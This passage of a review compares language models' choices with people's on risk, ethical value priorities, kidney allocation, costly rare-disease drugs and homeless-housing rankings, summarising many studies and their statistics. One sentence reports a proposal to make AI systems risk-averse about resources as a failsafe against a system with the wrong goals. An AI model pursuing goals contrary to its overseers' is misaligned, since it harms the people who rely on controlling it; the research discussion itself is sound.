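The two studies also set different tasks. Mikaelson and colleagues mostly asked what the model would choose, while Song and colleagues asked what a particular person would choose. A model can calculate the expected value correctly and still predict that a person will avoid the gamble, because its training data contains a lot about people being risk-averse. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) supports this explanation. It used a game with an infinite expected payoff, which people typically offer only a small sum to play, and found that prompts with human cues often lowered the models' bids. Running the newest models through the four cities' lotteries, once answering as themselves and once as the respondents,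 would show how much of the difference between the studies comes from the task and how much from the model generation.

A third difference is the form of the answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* had 12 models choose between investments by answering with a single letter, and found all of them risk-averse. Its estimates of their risk aversion varied by a factor of nearly four, enough that the least risk-averse model would choose a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 30% over one of 8% with a standard deviation of 15%, while the most risk-averse would make the opposite choice. Most of these models were small or from earlier generations, the single-letter format left no room for calculation, and investment is the one subject on which even GPT-5.6 Sol was cautious.

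Safety training can have the opposite effect to mathematical training. In *AI as Decision-Maker* (2025), Ouyang, Yun and Zheng studied 50 models and found that tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. In an earlier version of the work, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), they trained a small Mistral model on all three qualities, after which it described itself as risk-averse in 98% of its answers.

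### When to want a risk-neutral adviser

Risk neutrality suits decisions that are small, numerous and independent of each other. Over 100 separate gambles, each with an even chance of paying £0 or £100, the average payoff will almost always be between £40 and £60. An adviser with a g of 0.5 who sold each gamble for £25 would give up about half the money for protection that averaging over so many gambles already provides. A lender with thousands of small loans is in roughly this position, but a surgeon with one donor organ is not.

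Repeating a gamble stops helping when losses compound. Suppose the flood town's council stakes its whole reserve every year on a project that is equally likely to increase the reserve by 60% or halve it. The expected gain is 5% a year, so a risk-neutral adviser would recommend the project every time. But after ten good years and ten bad ones, in any order, 11% of the reserve would be left.

A single irreversible loss raises the same problem. Suppose a town's assets are worth £50 million and a flood, with a 1% chance each year, would destroy £40 million of them. The expected loss is £400,000 a year, so a risk-neutral adviser would reject a wall that costs £700,000 a year, even if it stopped every flood. An adviser with a g of 1 would pay up to about £800,000 a year for the wall, and one with a g of 2 up to about £1.9 million. All three accept the hydrologists' figures, but they value the wall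 differently because the risk-neutral adviser gives every pound lost the same weight, while the other two give more weight to losses that leave the town with less.

The experiments give little evidence of how models would advise on such a wall. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even chances, and they acknowledge that rare, extreme outcomes need separate study. A council would also have records of past floods rather than stated odds. Ge and colleagues found that all models moved away from expected-value choices when they saw a history of outcomes instead of probabilities, and that conversational models did so much more than reasoning models.

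Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish an AI adviser that acts as its user's proxy, and should copy the user's attitude to risk, from an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude the developer sets or limits. A cautious saver may want a proxy. A council has thousands of residents with different attitudes, so it would have to choose one attitude openly, and copying the average resident would still overrule many of them. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, suggest making AI systems themselves risk-averse about resources as a failsafe, because a system with the wrong goals would then tend to prefer low-risk strategies with modest rewards.

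Developers can set a model's attitude to risk to some extent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes training a small Llama model towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, one of them close to neutral. The model's choices closely matched both targets. Telling a model to take more risks may not be enough. When Ouyang and colleagues instructed their retrained Mistral model to seek risk, it remained cautious.

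## Which ethical principles models put first

Suppose an engineer asks a model to help plan a flood-warning app. Collecting residents' locations would make the warnings more accurate but reduce residents' privacy. The model's advice will depend on which principles it puts first. Several studies have compared models' priorities with people's.

### Five values out of twelve

The most direct comparison between models and people reuses a survey of Americans. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) took 12 values, mainly from published ethics guidelines, and asked people to pick the five that matter most for AI systems. The final samples included 516 people chosen to match the US population and 140 AI practitioners. In the representative sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability.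 Practitioners picked fairness more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often.

Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, asked language models the same questions. They screened 23 models, kept the 15 that answered most consistently, and reported detailed results for the top eight, including o1-preview, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model answered every prompt 50 times.

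The eight models' top five were fairness (in 99% of runs), safety (98%), transparency (97%), accountability (94%) and privacy (88%). The practitioners had the same five, so the Jaccard overlap is 1.0. The public's top five included performance instead of fairness, so its overlap with the models' is 0.67. Across all 12 values, the models' rankings had correlations of 0.69 to 0.88 with the practitioners' and 0.37 to 0.53 with the public's.

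The gap between those two ranges is less certain than it looks. The averages are about 0.79 and 0.47, but with only 12 values their 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from roughly 0.40 to 0.94 and from −0.14 to 0.82. All eight models show a gap in the same direction, but they gave nearly the same answers, so they hardly count as eight separate tests.

In the second task, the models rated the importance of seven of the values for AI systems in medicine, banking, marketing and film streaming. Yamani and colleagues conclude that the models were again closer to practitioners than to the public overall. This was true of five of the eight models, but the average correlation was slightly higher with the public (0.70) than with practitioners (0.68). The models also rated performance highest and safety second lowest, although they had earlier named safety in 98% of runs and left performance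 out of their top five.

The third task set values against each other in pairs. Models put safety above both autonomy and transparency, and generally put privacy and fairness above performance. Their answers correlated at between 0.80 and 0.89 with those of both human groups, which largely agreed with each other on these questions.

The main evidence that models resemble practitioners more than the public is therefore the swap between fairness and performance in the first task. When Jakesch and colleagues asked the public to choose directly between those two values, respondents split almost evenly.

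The human data have limits too. The survey predates ChatGPT, and most of the practitioners came from an open call on Twitter. Of the practitioners, 52% described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the public. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this gap explains about 27% of the difference between the two groups over fairness. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The detailed results cover only the most consistent models, which makes models look more unanimous than they are and leaves out GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

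### Where the models' five values come from

One possible source is the text that models learn from, since people who work on AI probably produce much of the online writing about AI ethics. Yamani and colleagues suggest that developers' values may also enter through system design, and that the people who rate answers during later training are often skilled annotators or specialists.

The models' choices could reflect published ethics guidelines rather than any special link to practitioners. An earlier review cited by Jakesch and colleagues found that these guidelines largely converge on transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy, the same five values the models chose. A model that had learned only which words usually accompany "responsible AI" would give the same answer.

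The rest of the models' choices fit this explanation. Practitioners spread their choices widely and picked inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did. Of the 500 choices a model makes in 100 runs, about 476 went to the five guideline values, 12 to human autonomy and 12 to the other six values combined, so the models' choices show little of the practitioners' wider spread. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model that always gave the practitioners' most common answers would also leave out their less common ones.

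Comparing a model before and after its later training would help to separate the explanations. The text is the source if the five values already lead after pretraining, and the developers' choices matter more if they lead only afterwards. Researchers could also train a small model on text with the ethics guidelines removed, or ask about qualities of AI in everyday words that no guideline uses. Yamani and colleagues tried synonyms, and the top five stayed the same for seven of the eight models, but replacements such as "non-discrimination" and "data protection" are also guideline terms.

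DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and Llama, from Meta, chose the same five values. One company's principles are therefore unlikely to explain the agreement, though all the developers may have drawn on the same guidelines.

### The same order with larger gaps

In a larger study, *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models what makes an AI system work well and grouped the answers into six themes. They then had 75 models and 376 US adults rate the importance of two statements per theme from 0 to 10.

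| Theme | Models' average | People's average |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and responsibility | 9.81 | 6.93 |
| Social good | 9.74 | 7.25 |
| Performance | 9.24 | 6.73 |
| Adaptive capacity (learning and improving) | 9.04 | 7.46 |
| Relational integration (trust and ease of use) | 8.83 | 6.88 |
| Agency (setting its own goals) | 1.79 | 3.55 |

Lau and colleagues conclude that most models rank the themes in the same order as people do, and that some exaggerate the differences between them. On average, for example, people rated agency 3.5 points below the mean of the other themes, while models rated it 7.5 points below.

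People and models share an order mostly because both rate agency low. The two columns have a correlation of 0.98, but this falls to 0.04 without agency. People's averages for the other five themes are all within 0.73 points of each other, so the order among them is weak, and models did not reproduce it. Performance came last of the five for people and third for models, whereas in the survey of 12 values the public ranked it higher than models did. The lists differ, since Lau and colleagues combine safety, fairness, privacy and transparency into one theme, but the reversal makes it risky to say that models give performance less priority than the public does.

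To score each model, the researchers subtracted each profile's own average, which removes the difference in level, and then combined two measures:

fidelity = r × 1 / (1 + RMSE)

Here r is the correlation between the model's and people's profiles, and RMSE is the typical size of the remaining differences. For the average ratings in the table, r is 0.98 and RMSE is 1.56, so the score is 0.38. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest of the 75 models, at 0.575, while the much newer GPT-5.2 scored 0.303. The median person scored only 0.317, because individuals differ from the human average.

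Lau and colleagues warn that a model's rating from 0 to 10 may not mean the same thing as a person's. Nobody has established that people and models produce their ratings in comparable ways, and the instructions told people to answer as users of AI but models to answer "as an AI model". Subtracting the averages doesn't correct for a tendency to use the ends of the scale, so GPT-5.2's low score could reflect that tendency rather than different priorities.

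The *Moral Machine* dilemmas avoid that problem by offering a choice between two options, and models exaggerate human preferences there too. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* reports that most GPT-4o models favoured sparing people who obey the law more strongly than humans did (an effect of 0.8, against 0.4 in humans). They also had a stronger preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers (above 0.5, against 0.1).

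Other human preferences were weaker or reversed in the models. GPT-4o models favoured the young over the old by only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for people, and slightly favoured overweight characters over fit ones. Claude 3 Opus favoured people of low social status, whereas people favour those of high status. Training against discrimination could explain these results, but it doesn't explain why several models favoured women more strongly than people did.

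Takemoto (2026) tested 75 model configurations in a follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, and found that larger models came closer to the human pattern. The distance from human preferences fell by about 21% for each tenfold increase in size, so halving it would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Release date made no difference after accounting for size. Lau and colleagues found no reliable benefit from size in their ratings, so how closely a model matches people on one set of values is a poor guide to how closely it matches them on another.

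### Stated and applied priorities

Yamani and colleagues added a fourth task to compare the models' stated priorities (the values they describe as most important) with their applied priorities (the values their choices favour in a concrete task). The eight models ranked software requirements for a glucose monitor, a credit card default predictor, a music playlist predictor and an advertising system. The requirements represented six of the values. OpenAI's o1-mini drafted them from descriptions of real applications, and the researchers edited and reviewed them.

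This gave 192 comparisons between a value's rank in the requirements task and its rank in the earlier importance ratings. The earlier ratings predicted ranks in the requirements task only a little better than chance. The ranks matched exactly in 17.7% of cases and were within two places of each other in 79%, compared with 16.7% and 66.7% expected from two random orderings of six values.

Safety produced the most mismatches, with 14. Most models did not rate it as extremely important for marketing or streaming, but they gave it high priority when it appeared as a requirement for those systems. Transparency had the next most, with nine, and models rated it highly for banking but ranked the transparency requirement low. In the direct trade-offs, models had generally chosen fairness and privacy over performance, but they ranked the performance requirement first or second for every system except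 banking.

These mismatches may have ordinary causes. An engineer can consider transparency very important and still schedule it late, because there is nothing to explain until the system works. Each requirement is also only one specific example of a value, and "safety" in an advertising system could mean many things. No people did the fourth task, so we don't know whether practitioners would have been more consistent than the models.

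The size of the gap also depends on which answers researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* compares 24 models' abstract rankings of 16 values with the values their choices favoured in moral dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because its weak preferences no longer counted. When models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to around zero or below, because few definite choices remained.

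In the same experiments, including a model's stated ranking in its instructions and telling the model to follow it rarely helped. This made the Claude models less consistent with their own rankings.

### Everyday tasks and dilemmas

Values can also influence tasks that don't mention them. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) compared how 100 US crowdworkers and six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 30 everyday tasks. Each model did every task 100 times. On 21 of the 30, all six models differed significantly from the people.

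Some of the differences are large. Offered a fruit basket for $50 at a farmers' market or $45 at a chain store, 76% of people chose the market. Claude chose it every time, but the other five models chose it in at most 5% of runs. When dividing pupils into two maths groups, people and GPT-4o generally mixed abilities, while the other models usually separated high scorers from low scorers.

Models sometimes differed significantly from people while preferring the same option as the majority. Every model chose to pay $15 for a battery from a shop that protects customers' data rather than $12.50 at a shop that sells their data, and 70% of people did the same. The models differed from people only because they made this choice in every run. The choice is also consistent with the high rank of privacy in the models' stated priorities.

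Arunasalam and colleagues found that changing the order of the options could substantially change the models' choices, but no order they tried produced human-like results. Neither the people nor the models spent real money, a common weakness of such studies. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) addresses this weakness by having 20 models carry out the tasks they choose, though it studies models' preferences about work.

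Personal advice involves harder trade-offs, such as whether to move to a city for a more fulfilling life or stay in a stable small town. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) took 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, had GPT-4o name the main value behind each option, and grouped these values into four broad categories. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose an option in every dilemma. All three favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection, which had the lowest win rate of the four categories. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of choices unchanged.

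Chen and colleagues had no human choices to compare with, so this doesn't show that models give relationships less weight than people do. People who ask strangers whether to end a friendship may have good reasons to end it, and a sensible human adviser might also choose growth in most of these cases. The advice other Reddit users gave would be a natural comparison.

*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) found nearly the opposite order when it ranked ten basic human values by the forced choices of eight models. Seven of the models ranked benevolence third, behind universalism (concern for all people and nature) and security but ahead of self-direction. The eighth, Grok 4.1 Fast, ranked self-direction second. The two studies used different models and different dilemmas, so neither order can be taken as the general priorities of language models.

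### Newer models and physicians

Medicine offers a comparison with newer models and with professionals who made the same choices. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 50 clinical dilemmas to 25 physicians and 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each case had two medically reasonable options that favoured different values among autonomy, beneficence (the patient's best interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. The researchers inferred each decision-maker's weights, w, from the choices:

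ln[p / (1 − p)] = Σ w_v Δ_v

Here p is the probability of choosing the first option. For each value v, an option scores 1 if it promotes the value, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it violates it, and Δ is the first option's score minus the second's. Suppose the first option is to discharge a psychiatric patient, which promotes autonomy and is neutral on beneficence, and the second is to hold the patient, which violates autonomy and promotes beneficence. Δ is then 2 for autonomy and −1 for beneficence. A doctor who gives each value a weight of 0.5 would choose discharge 62% of the time. Raising the weight on beneficence to 1.5 would lower that to 38%.

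Most of the models' priorities fell within the range of the individual physicians' priorities, but this is a fairly easy test to pass because some of that range is noise. Each physician answered each case only once, and for 14 of the 25 there were too few answers to distinguish their weights from equal ones. The scores for the options are also open to dispute, since other physicians who rescored them agreed with the original scores 70% of the time.

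The models differed from the physicians more clearly in how much their answers varied. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and its answers varied no more in cases where physicians disagreed. Chandak and colleagues note that patients who see different doctors encounter different priorities, whereas a single widely used model would apply its own priorities to large numbers of patients.

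## Who gets scarce treatment or housing

A model's priorities have the most effect when there isn't enough to go round, because helping one person then means turning another away. Researchers have asked models to make such choices about donor kidneys, very expensive drugs, supported housing and imaginary pirate treasure. They mostly compared the models' choices with those of members of the public. Only one study included caseworkers, who make such decisions for a living, and it used records of which households received housing.

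### One kidney, two patients

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1, 14 choices that people had faced in an earlier experiment. Each choice was between two patients who needed the same kidney, and the instructions said that the one who missed out would probably die within a year. The models were given only each patient's age, number of dependent children and daily drinks before diagnosis. The patients differed in one of these traits in nine of the pairs, and in two or three in the other five. Each model completed the whole set 60 times.

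Most people favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, and so did every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the paper's appendix, that model chose a 55-year-old over a 32-year-old with the same habits, and it chose the heavier drinker in two of the three pairs that differed only in drinking. These results may be a recording error, because the model favoured young patients and light drinkers in a second experiment.

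Models differed on whether to favour patients with more children. Most people chose the patient with more dependants, as did GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models, but Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with fewer in 65% to 92% of runs. Models also differed when the younger patient had fewer children. Between a 32-year-old with two children and an 18-year-old with none, GPT-4o chose the 18-year-old every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the parent in 97% of runs. Answers were least stable when the patients had different numbers of children. When the researchers reversed the order of the patients, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its choice in five of the 14 pairs, and all five involved such a difference.

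The second experiment tested how people and models weigh several traits at once. It used eight patient profiles. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. In the earlier research, 289 people had judged all 28 possible pairs, and each model judged every pair 30 times. People and models agreed on which two profiles were chosen most often and which two least often. In ranking the other four, people gave age more weight than drinking, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and three other models did the reverse.

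Some models let a single trait decide almost every choice. Llama 3.3 70B nearly always chose the lighter drinker, and the DeepSeek models nearly always chose the younger patient, whatever the other traits were. Economists call such an ordering lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. People were more flexible. They usually put age first but might still choose a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer.

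GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku treated drinking as the most important trait when they could see their earlier answers, and age when they could not. A hospital using one of these models could therefore get a different ranking of patients if it discussed them all in a single chat than if it opened a new chat for each decision.

Dickerson and colleagues also used scenarios that another team had written to divide people. Where one patient was better on every trait, more than 90% of people typically chose the same patient, and so did the models. In several of the contested cases, most models chose the patient that most people had not. Compared with people, the models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours a patient could work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list and obesity.

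### How often people and models choose differently

Across the 14 original pairs, 17.3% of human choices went against the majority. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku). The comparison is fair for what Dickerson and colleagues want to learn, which is what happens when an institution uses one system for every case, although repeated runs of one model aren't equivalent to answers from many people. As with the physicians' dilemmas, a single model could turn down the same type of patient every time.

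People also hesitate more than the models do. When the researchers added a third option, "Flip a coin", people chose it at a fairly even rate across the pairs, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, though much less often than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" changed some models' answers, but the models still rarely chose the third option.

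Training on human decisions helped somewhat. The researchers fine-tuned four small open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, then tested how well the models predicted 1,320 later decisions by the same people. Qwen3-14B improved the most, with accuracy rising from 58% to 77% when there were two options, where guessing would give 50%, and from 45% to 66% when people could also flip a coin. A decision tree, a simple set of branching rules, did about as well after training on the same data (78% and 64%).

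The fine-tuned models learned to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Larger models also struggled to learn one individual's priorities from examples. After seeing 20 of a person's decisions, GPT-4o predicted the next 20 with 57% accuracy, compared with 61% without the examples. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions reached 82%, so the examples contained useful information that GPT-4o failed to use.

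### Patients whose habits contributed to their illness

Three of the same researchers then studied whether a patient's own conduct should count (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*). In their scenarios, two patients are identical except that patient B smokes, drinks heavily, abuses drugs or eats badly, which can contribute to kidney failure. The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and ran seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 configurations. The human answers came from an earlier study.

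People and models agreed that B was responsible for the habit, with average ratings of 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. This is unsurprising, since few people would deny that smokers are responsible for smoking. The two groups were also fairly close on whether B was responsible for the illness (3.94 for people and 3.76 for models) and for missing out on the transplant (3.56 and 3.37). Both were more lenient if B had quit after the diagnosis, especially about the missed transplant.

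People and models no longer agreed when they had to choose who should receive the kidney. In each of these scenarios, B had given up the habit, and B's doctor expected no relapse and the same recovery and life expectancy as for A. Respondents could choose A, choose B or decide randomly. Among people, 67.6% chose A, 3.2% chose B and about 29% chose the random option. Reasoning configurations chose A 9.4% of the time and non-reasoning ones 24.7%. Most configurations chose the random option in nearly every answer.

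A few models behaved differently. Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to A almost every time. The 11 non-reasoning configurations gave it to A in 24.7% of trials on average, and Llama 4 Scout alone accounts for about nine percentage points of that. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern, but it gave the kidney to B in about 20% of trials.

The models' decisions were consistent with their stated views. On average, they rated the statement that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of B's habit at 5.6 out of 7, while people rated it at 3.9. With software requirements, by contrast, there were mismatches between models' stated and applied priorities. Hosseini and colleagues describe a "judgment-consequence gap", in which models judge B to be at fault but don't treat that as a reason for B to go without.

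The researchers argue that this reflects a stable commitment to fair procedure and not just a wish to avoid controversy. In a follow-up with five reasoning configurations, models sometimes rated B as highly responsible and still chose randomly. In 97% of those cases, the explanation first acknowledged B's responsibility and then appealed to fairness. This is limited evidence of a deeper commitment, because the researchers classified the explanations mainly by keywords, and a model trained to avoid discrimination would probably learn to write about equal treatment as well as to practise it. They also say that reasoning widens the gap. Switching it on raised the rate of random choice from 81.5% to 88.0%, but two of the seven model families accounted for most of the change.

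What B knew or could have found out also affected models' ratings more than people's. Models rated B's responsibility for the kidney failure at 5.07 out of 7 when B had known that the habit was dangerous, but at 2.08 when B had no easy access to this information. Their ratings fell similarly when another person or an AI agent had told B that the habit was safe. People's average ratings on the same question varied by only 0.41 points depending on what B knew or could have found out.

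### Why models avoid the coin in one study and choose it in the other

These two results seem to conflict, since models hardly ever flipped a coin in the first study but chose at random about 83% of the time in the second. The studies differ in several ways.

| | Dickerson and colleagues | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between patients | Age, drinking and children, separately or combined | One harmful habit, now given up |
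| Medical prospects | Not stated | Stated to be equal |
| Third option | "Flip a coin" | "Decide randomly" |
| Other questions | None | Fairness, responsibility and fault |
| Models | Nine, from 2024 and 2025 | Twelve, from late 2024 to 2026 |

The wording of the third option had little effect on how often models chose it. Hosseini and colleagues retested five of the models with different labels, and the models chose the option 79% of the time when it was "decide randomly" and 74% when it was "flip a coin". The surrounding questions had a larger effect. When the researchers asked each question separately, with no other questions or scenarios shown, random choice across all 19 configurations fell from 83% to 64%, which is still far above the rate in the first study.

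Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to the patients' traits. They think models decide readily when patients differ in something that commonly counts in allocation, such as age or general health, and choose at random when patients differ only in blame. But this explanation is incomplete, because the patients in three of the first study's pairs differed only in drinking, and the models still usually chose the lighter drinker.

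The statement about medical prospects could explain those three pairs. If a model knows only that one patient had two drinks a day and the other had none, it may infer that the first is less likely to do well after the transplant. In the second study, models are told that both patients have the same prospects, which leaves only blame as a reason to favor one. One model's results on hip surgery, where smoking doesn't cause the patient's condition but makes infection and slow healing more likely, fit this explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5, run without reasoning, chose the non-smoker in 85% of the hip trials but chose at random in all the kidney and lung cancer trials. Across all the models, though, the difference between hip surgery and the other two settings was not significant.

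The age of the models may also matter. Only Llama 3.3 70B was in both studies, and it was the model most sensitive to the wording of the third option. But the older models did choose a coin flip in some conditions. When Dickerson and colleagues removed the memory of earlier questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped a coin in two of the pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B always did so in one.

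Models therefore most likely decide between patients when a trait seems to affect the benefit of the transplant, and choose at random when it reflects only on the patient's conduct. The rest of the conversation probably also influences which they do. To test this directly, researchers could give both generations of models the pairs of patients who differ only in drinking, with and without the sentence saying that their prospects are equal.

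### Rare diseases and costly drugs

Rare diseases raise a different problem of scarcity, because one patient's drug can cost more than $2 million. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 208 short cases to 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each case offered two medically defensible options that favoured different values. The study used the same four values as the study of physicians' dilemmas, and defined justice as the fair use of limited resources. Every model chose justice more often than any other value, picking it in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was an option.

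Zhao and colleagues conclude that models put equal distribution ahead of patients' needs, but their definition of "equality" makes this sound more egalitarian than it is. The category covers whether an expensive therapy is justified when it uses a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A model that rejects a $2 million drug to protect the budget therefore counts as favouring equality, though a reader might call this cost control.

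Zhao and colleagues also report that models' values depend on who is making the decision. In an analysis of three GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that respected the patient's autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did. For example, a model that chose autonomy in 40% of committee cases would choose it in about 79% of individual ones. But committees and individuals appear in different cases, so some of the effect could come from the subject matter.

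The same overlap makes the main result harder to interpret. In that analysis, 91% of the responses where justice was an option concerned a committee's decision. The models may favour justice in general, or they may favour it specifically when a committee is in charge, because ensuring justice is arguably a committee's job.

The study has no human benchmark, so it can't show whether 57% to 70% is high. Ethics committees might choose justice just as often in these cases, or much less often. Zhao and colleagues plan to put the cases to clinical ethicists and rare-disease specialists. Another limitation is that a model, GPT-4.1, wrote the cases. Simulated experts criticised the drafts, then six human reviewers with medical or biomedical backgrounds checked them.

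### Is the human majority the right standard?

Both kidney studies compare models with what most members of the public chose, but a transplant service's rules may exclude some of the traits the public cares about. Dickerson and colleagues say they are studying value judgements, not testing real allocation policy, which also depends on medical compatibility, logistics and regulation.

If a service's rules ignore family size, two patients who differ only in their number of children have an equal claim to the kidney. A model that favours the patient with more children, as GPT-4o did, would agree with the public but break the rules. Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference for the patient with fewer children would break the rules and also disagree with the public. Flipping a coin, which models rarely chose to do, could be the best answer under such rules.

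Harmful habits are a harder case. Hosseini and colleagues note that there is no consensus that allocation based on behaviour is justified, and they do not treat the human majority's choice as correct. The argument for that choice is that if someone has to go without, it should be the person whose conduct helped to cause the need. But both patients would die without the kidney and would benefit equally from it, which is an argument for choosing at random. Penalising unhealthy habits could also penalise people from communities that had less chance to learn about the risks.

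People's own answers weaken the first argument as a defence of their choices. Blame usually depends on what someone knew or could have known, yet people's ratings hardly changed when B had no way of finding out about the danger. Nearly a third of people also declined to give A priority. The human samples in both studies are mainly Western, and views about what people deserve vary between cultures.

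There is a stronger case for using public opinion to set the rules than to decide individual cases. Once a service has consulted the public and set its rules, a useful model would apply them, even when they conflict with majority opinion or the choice the model would make without them. Neither kidney study tested whether models do this, because the prompts gave them no rules. A clinician who relied on a model without such rules could easily misread its advice. If the model's output agreed that a patient was responsible for the illness, the clinician might expect it to give that patient lower priority, but most of the models tested would leave the choice to chance.

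### Housing for homeless families and adults

Homelessness services in the United States have explicit rules for setting priorities, because federal policy requires them to consider how vulnerable each household is. Staff ask about matters such as health, safety and time without a home, and a scoring system turns the answers into points. Caseworkers see the score but can use their own judgement. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) uses real assessments from St. Louis, covering 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. It compares models with two official scores, the VI-SPDAT and the Risk/Medical Frailty Score (RMFS), and with what caseworkers actually did.

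The researchers ran two small open models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, on their own computers to keep the data confidential. For each pair of households, the model chose which should get transitional housing, a scarce and intensive form of support, and which should get emergency shelter. The researchers tested about 40% of all possible pairs, including about 97,000 pairs of families, and used a method related to the Bradley-Terry model to turn the choices into a ranking. They did this twice for each model. The table gives Spearman correlations. Each comparison between a model and an official score has two figures, one for each run.

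| | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, first run with second | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek, first run with second | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama with VI-SPDAT | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| DeepSeek with VI-SPDAT | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |
| Llama with RMFS | −0.01, 0.12 | 0.09, −0.01 | −0.02, −0.03 |
| DeepSeek with RMFS | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.12, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.03 |

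Repeated runs of the same model produced rankings that barely matched. Llama's two lists had a correlation of 0.25. At that level, only about one in five of the adults in the top tenth of the first list would normally be in the top tenth of the second, compared with one in ten if the lists were unrelated. A person's chance of housing would depend heavily on which run the service used.

Noise doesn't fully explain the poor match with the official scores. DeepSeek's ranking of single adults correlated at 0.48 with its own repeat, so it could correlate at up to about √0.48, or 0.69, with a score that measured exactly what the model was judging. The actual correlations with the VI-SPDAT were 0.12 and 0.07. Llama's were all negative, so it tended slightly to rank households lower when the VI-SPDAT rated them as more vulnerable.

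One reason may be that the prompt told the models that providers consider household need, but not that the most vulnerable should come first, as they do in the official system. A model could reasonably give transitional housing to the household most likely to do well there. In a separate test with ten published pairs of households, Pokharel and colleagues gave eight larger or better-known models only a prediction of each household's risk of becoming homeless again. Seven generally favoured the household with the lower risk. The eighth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did so in only 6% of its decisions. Models given the same information can therefore have opposite priorities for scarce housing.

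The researchers compared the eight models with 458 members of the public who had judged the same pairs of households in an earlier experiment on how risk scores sway decisions. They describe the models as similar to lay people in this test. When shown only the household data, both people and models favoured the higher-risk household in some pairs and the lower-risk one in others. This similarity is little help to a homelessness agency, because the agency needs to follow its own rules and the people in the comparison had never worked in homelessness services.

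Pokharel and colleagues also examined which answers most influenced the small models' rankings. These changed from one run to the next and often included missing answers. In one of Llama's rankings of families, "couch-hopping" had by far the largest influence, while "couch-surfing", which means much the same thing, had a tiny influence in the opposite direction. Estimates for such rare answers can be unreliable, but a sensible measure of vulnerability would not treat the two phrases so differently.

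The last comparison was with caseworkers' decisions, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen household that received intensive housing support ranks above a randomly chosen one that did not. A ranking no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

| | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-SPDAT | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
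| RMFS | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Llama, two runs | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| DeepSeek, two runs | 0.52, 0.51 | 0.51, 0.54 | 0.54, 0.51 |

For single adults, the VI-SPDAT predicted caseworkers' decisions best, and Llama did about as well as the RMFS. For families and young people, neither the official scores nor the models predicted the decisions well, so the models' failure doesn't show that they are worse than the current system. Whether a household gets housing also depends on what is available that week, which no ranking of households can capture.

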